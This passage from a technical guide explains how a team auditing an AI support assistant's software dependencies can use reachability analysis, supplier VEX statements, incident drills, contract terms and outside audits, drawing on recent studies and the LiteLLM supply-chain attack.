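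Reachability analysis can remove many alerts. *SCARVA* (2026) reports that the tool VulTracer eliminated 94% of the false alarms from the standard JavaScript scanner. Zhou and colleagues found that most of their false alarms concerned code the projects never used. One Ruby project had ten alerts for activesupport, a large library. Almost all of them concerned attacks over the web, but the project used only a small, unrelated part of the library.

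Finding the alerts that reachability analysis wrongly dismisses is harder. For *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 75 real alerts from popular projects, spending about half an hour on each. The project was truly affected in only 22 cases. The researchers ran Google's OSV-Scanner with and without its reachability analysis on the 30 alerts for Go projects.

| Test | Alerts before | Alerts after | Real flaws before | Real flaws after |
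|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 16 projects in four languages | 113 | 42 | 9 | 9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 12 Go projects | 121 | 31 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shi and colleagues, 30 Go cases | 29 | 21 | 7 | 6 |

The seemingly ideal result in the first row is partly circular, because Zhou and colleagues confirmed many of the flaws by checking whether the project referred to the vulnerable function, which is nearly the same test as the filter. In the second row, they counted all 90 removed alerts as false because the call analysis had removed them. The third row is the fairest test because the experts' judgments didn't depend on the tool. It shows a smaller benefit, and one of the seven real flaws was lost. With so few real flaws, the true rate of loss could be much higher or lower.

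A second Go tool, govulncheck, did worse. It needs a project that builds successfully, so it could analyse only 19 of the 30 cases. It reported two of the seven real flaws. A script that treats "no alert" as "not affected" would have dismissed the other five.

Python is hard to analyze this way. Joern's graph showed 123 functions in asciinema as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 such functions ran. Asciinema stores the code for each command, such as "play" or "record", and later calls the one the user chose. The graph had no arrow for that call, so everything called through it looked unreachable. Restoring four missing arrows made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. A security scanner had flagged one place in each of five supposedly unreachable functions, and all five ran.

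Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose these programs because Joern's graph disagreed with the hand-drawn one, so a typical program would probably give better results. But the assistant's gateway library might well choose a provider's code by name in the same way. The team should therefore record which functions execute when it runs its tests. If the flawed function runs, it is reachable, whatever the graph shows. If it doesn't, the team should record the answer as "unknown" and move the flaw down the list without closing it. *CAPE* (2026) describes a ranking engine that goes further and classes a component as not exploitable when the engine finds no path to it, which is hard to justify given these results.

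A program may be safe even when it can reach vulnerable code. *SCARVA* describes the MongoDB database, which contains a vulnerable compression library called Brotli. MongoDB can reach the flawed code, but its default settings never select it. A call graph would not show those settings, so somebody has to read the configuration.

AI agents can now do some of this reading. In Shi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged 89% and 88% of the cases correctly, at about $1.08 and $0.60 per case. GPT-5.5 missed about six of the 22 real problems, while Opus 4.6 missed two or three but raised more false alarms. Newer models have come out since, and the team can test one on alerts it has already settled. For a severe flaw, a person should check the agent's evidence before accepting that the assistant isn't affected.

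### VEX statements

The team can't analyse the code inside a supplier's closed product, but the supplier can, and it can publish its findings as machine-readable Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statements. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), which the agency doesn't treat as official policy, specifies what a statement must contain. Each statement covers one vulnerability and one or more products, and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. An "affected" statement must describe what to do about the problem, and a "not affected" statement must give a reason, preferably one of five standard ones.

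| Reason | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The component isn't in the product | The supplier removed the library two versions ago |
| The component is there without the flawed code | The supplier's build leaves out an optional module |
| The product never runs the flawed code | The flaw is in writing files, and the product only reads them |
| An attacker can't control the flawed code | Only the product's own fixed settings reach it |
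| A built-in protection blocks the attack | The product rejects the oversized messages that trigger the flaw |

CISA accepts the last reason only if users can't switch off the protection. It also warns that VEX has no default status, so if a supplier has published nothing about a flaw, the team can't infer whether it affects the product.

Suppose a scanner finds a critical flaw in a compression library in the chip maker's image, and the chip maker has published a statement that its image never runs the flawed code. The team should check that the statement names the exact version the team uses and that its signature is genuine. The team should then search its own code for calls to the flawed function, because the statement covers only the image as delivered. If the team has added a program that calls the function, the assistant is affected even though the statement is true.

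As Zhou and colleagues point out, VEX transmits a judgment without checking it. It also moves the work of investigating a vulnerability from the customer to the supplier. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) calls issuing a VEX document a business decision for most suppliers. Cisco and other large companies publish them, but *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) reports finding no real-world inventory that contained CycloneDX VEX data. The open-source maintainers interviewed for *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) generally supported VEX only if it could be automated, and some considered it redundant because scanners already report vulnerabilities.

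Tools that generate VEX reports automatically can give very different results. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) tested seven of them on the same 48 container images, and the number of findings ranged from 191 to 18,680. The two most similar tools, Trivy and Grype, had 69% of their combined findings in common, and most pairs had far less. Every tool found vulnerabilities in a group of eight images that the public registry listed as having none. The team should give weight to a VEX statement only if it names a person or organisation that examined the product, and should treat a report that comes straight from a scanner as another scan.

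### Assigning repairs

Each finding needs one named person responsible for it, a deadline and a test that will show whether the repair worked. The test should usually be the one that revealed the problem. If the audit found an unrecorded service in the network log, someone should check a new log after the repair, because an edit to the inventory doesn't show that the problem is fixed.

The team may reasonably decide to leave some flaws alone. It should write down who accepted the risk, why, and when that acceptance expires.

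### Rehearsing an incident

The drill starts with an announcement that a malicious release of a package was available for two hours three weeks ago. The team must list every system that used the release and every key that now needs replacing. The organiser times how long the team takes to produce each list. Two hours is realistic because the malicious LiteLLM release in October was available for slightly less than that.

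A fast answer may be wrong, so the organiser needs to know the right one in advance. They can put a harmless test package in the company's private registry and install it in a few places without telling the participants. For the assistant, the full answer might be as follows.

| Where the package ran | Keys within its reach |
|---|---|
| Container build | Private registry key, code repository token |
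| Nightly adapter training | Dataset storage password, Hugging Face token |
| A programmer's laptop | SSH key, cloud login, coding agent's key |
| Production servers | Fallback provider's key, repair firm's key, database password |

Suppose the team produces its first list in 50 minutes but leaves out the nightly training job because its logs expired after two weeks. The list of keys takes another two hours because nobody had recorded which secrets each job could read. The team can easily fix both problems by keeping build logs for a year and adding secrets to the dependency graph, with an arrow from each job to the keys it can use.

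Scripts written by others also need testing. After the March attack, LiteLLM published two scripts from its users that search a company's build logs, but not its laptops, for the malicious versions. If GitHub no longer has a job's log or refuses access to it, the GitHub script skips the job without a warning, so it looks clean. The script's default time window also ends at 12:44 UTC, although PyPI didn't quarantine the packages until about 13:11 and LiteLLM's advice covers installations up to 16:00. A team that ran the script unchanged could have missed a build at 13:00.

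The drill should end with someone replacing one real key and confirming that the old one no longer works. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a leaked key that nobody had cancelled.

### The assistant's audit from start to finish

| Step | Finding | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Production is two releases behind the repository | Digest on the production servers | Audit the production image |
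| Reconcile | 14 packages in use aren't in the inventory, 11 of them from the chip maker's image | Image scan and file log | Generate the inventory from the finished image, starting this week |
| Reconcile | Nine recorded packages didn't turn up; seven are gone, but two run with the fallback model | Build instructions | Delete seven entries, keep two, and repeat the file log with the fallback switched on |
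| Reconcile | The embedding model is newer than the one that built the document index | Digests of both versions | Rebuild the index within two days |
| Reconcile | An error-reporting service receives customers' questions | Log of outgoing connections | Stop sending the questions today and record the service |
| Rank: first | The scanner can read the private registry key | List of secrets available to the scanning job | Remove the scanner's access and replace the key today |
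| Rank: second | Attackers are exploiting the flaw in the HTTP library | CISA's catalogue; the flawed function ran in tests | Install the fixed version today |
| Rank: third | The PDF reader has a severe flaw | Advisory; the conversion job has no secrets or network | Update it within a week |
| Rank: fourth | The chip maker's image contains a critical flaw | Signed VEX statement; search of the team's own code | Accept the risk for 30 days or until the image changes |
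| Drill | The team missed one of four places | Answer prepared by the organiser | Keep logs for a year and record each job's secrets |
| Next audit | A larger company is buying the repair firm | The firm's announcement | Audit again in six months, or when the sale closes |

Both discovery methods missed the two packages that run with the fallback model. A script had copied them into the image, so the scan had no record of them to read, and nobody had triggered the fallback during the recording. They account for two of the five missing packages that the formula predicted.

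The most urgent finding, the scanner's access to the key, wouldn't have changed either fraction because the inventory listed the scanner with the correct version. To find the problem, someone had to ask what the scanner could access.

### When to audit again

A fixed date prevents the team from postponing the audit indefinitely, and six months is a reasonable interval for a system of this size. The audit should happen sooner after events such as a new base model, a change in a supplier's ownership, a compromise anywhere in the graph or a failed drill.

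After every release, a script can collect the inventory, scan the image, compare the two lists, and alert someone if coverage falls below a set level. The ranking and the drill take people's time, so they can follow the longer schedule.

### Contract terms

The team's own discovery stops where a supplier's servers begin. Beyond that point, it can learn only what the supplier agrees to disclose. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, imagines a factory whose AI inspection tool begins missing defects after the vendor updates the model. Without a record of what changed, the manufacturer can't tell whether the cause is ordinary decline, poisoned data or a compromised component. The guide recommends contract terms that would help, and the support assistant's team could adapt them for its fallback provider and the repair firm:

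- The contract lists what the supplier's inventory must contain, including models, datasets, software and outside services.
- The supplier updates the inventory when it retrains a model or replaces a component, and gives notice of important changes before they reach production.
- The supplier states that the inventory is materially accurate and complete, reports compromised components, and allows an audit if a wrong entry contributed to a failure.
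- The supplier obtains the same information from its own suppliers.

If a supplier won't reveal a detail, Foley suggests a confidential disclosure, a review by an outside security firm, or escrow, in which a third party holds the information until the customer needs it. Foley also warns that a supplier's own assurance may not be enough evidence in a lawsuit or an investigation.

The team has more leverage over the repair firm, which needs the team's business, than over a large model provider. If the team can win only one concession, the most valuable is probably prompt notice of a compromise, including the exact times and the keys involved. The team can't start replacing keys until it knows about the attack.

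### Outside auditors and paperwork audits

An outside auditor can be more candid than an employee who built the system, and customers may trust the result more. Many customers ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's security controls, or for certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Newer products cover AI specifically. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the US accountants' professional body and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have launched what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Before buying any of these, the team should ask whether the auditor will search for dependencies independently or start from the team's own list.

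LiteLLM obtained its certifications through Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's accusation that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The original post, deepdelver's *Delve*, also alleges that all clients received identical reports. Delve denies the allegations and, according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. LiteLLM has since announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that it has issued an updated report and is working with another company, Vanta, on recertification.

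Even a certificate based on a genuine audit wouldn't have kept the malware out. TechCrunch notes that SOC 2 is supposed to cover a company's policies on software dependencies, but malicious code can still get through. For example, a policy that requires staff to pin every tool can pass a review while the build still downloads the newest version of a scanner.

Several signs suggest that an audit has checked only documents:

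- The auditor received the inventory from the company and never examined the running system.
- Coverage and accuracy are both 100%. For a system with dozens of packages, this probably means that someone generated both lists from the same lockfile.
- The company chose which builds the auditor would see.
- The evidence consists of policies and screenshots, with no digests or log entries that another person could check.
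- Staff closed findings by changing the inventory, and nobody repeated the test that had exposed the problem.

A customer who sees only the final report can ask the auditor to name one dependency that was in use but missing from the inventory, and to show how they found it.
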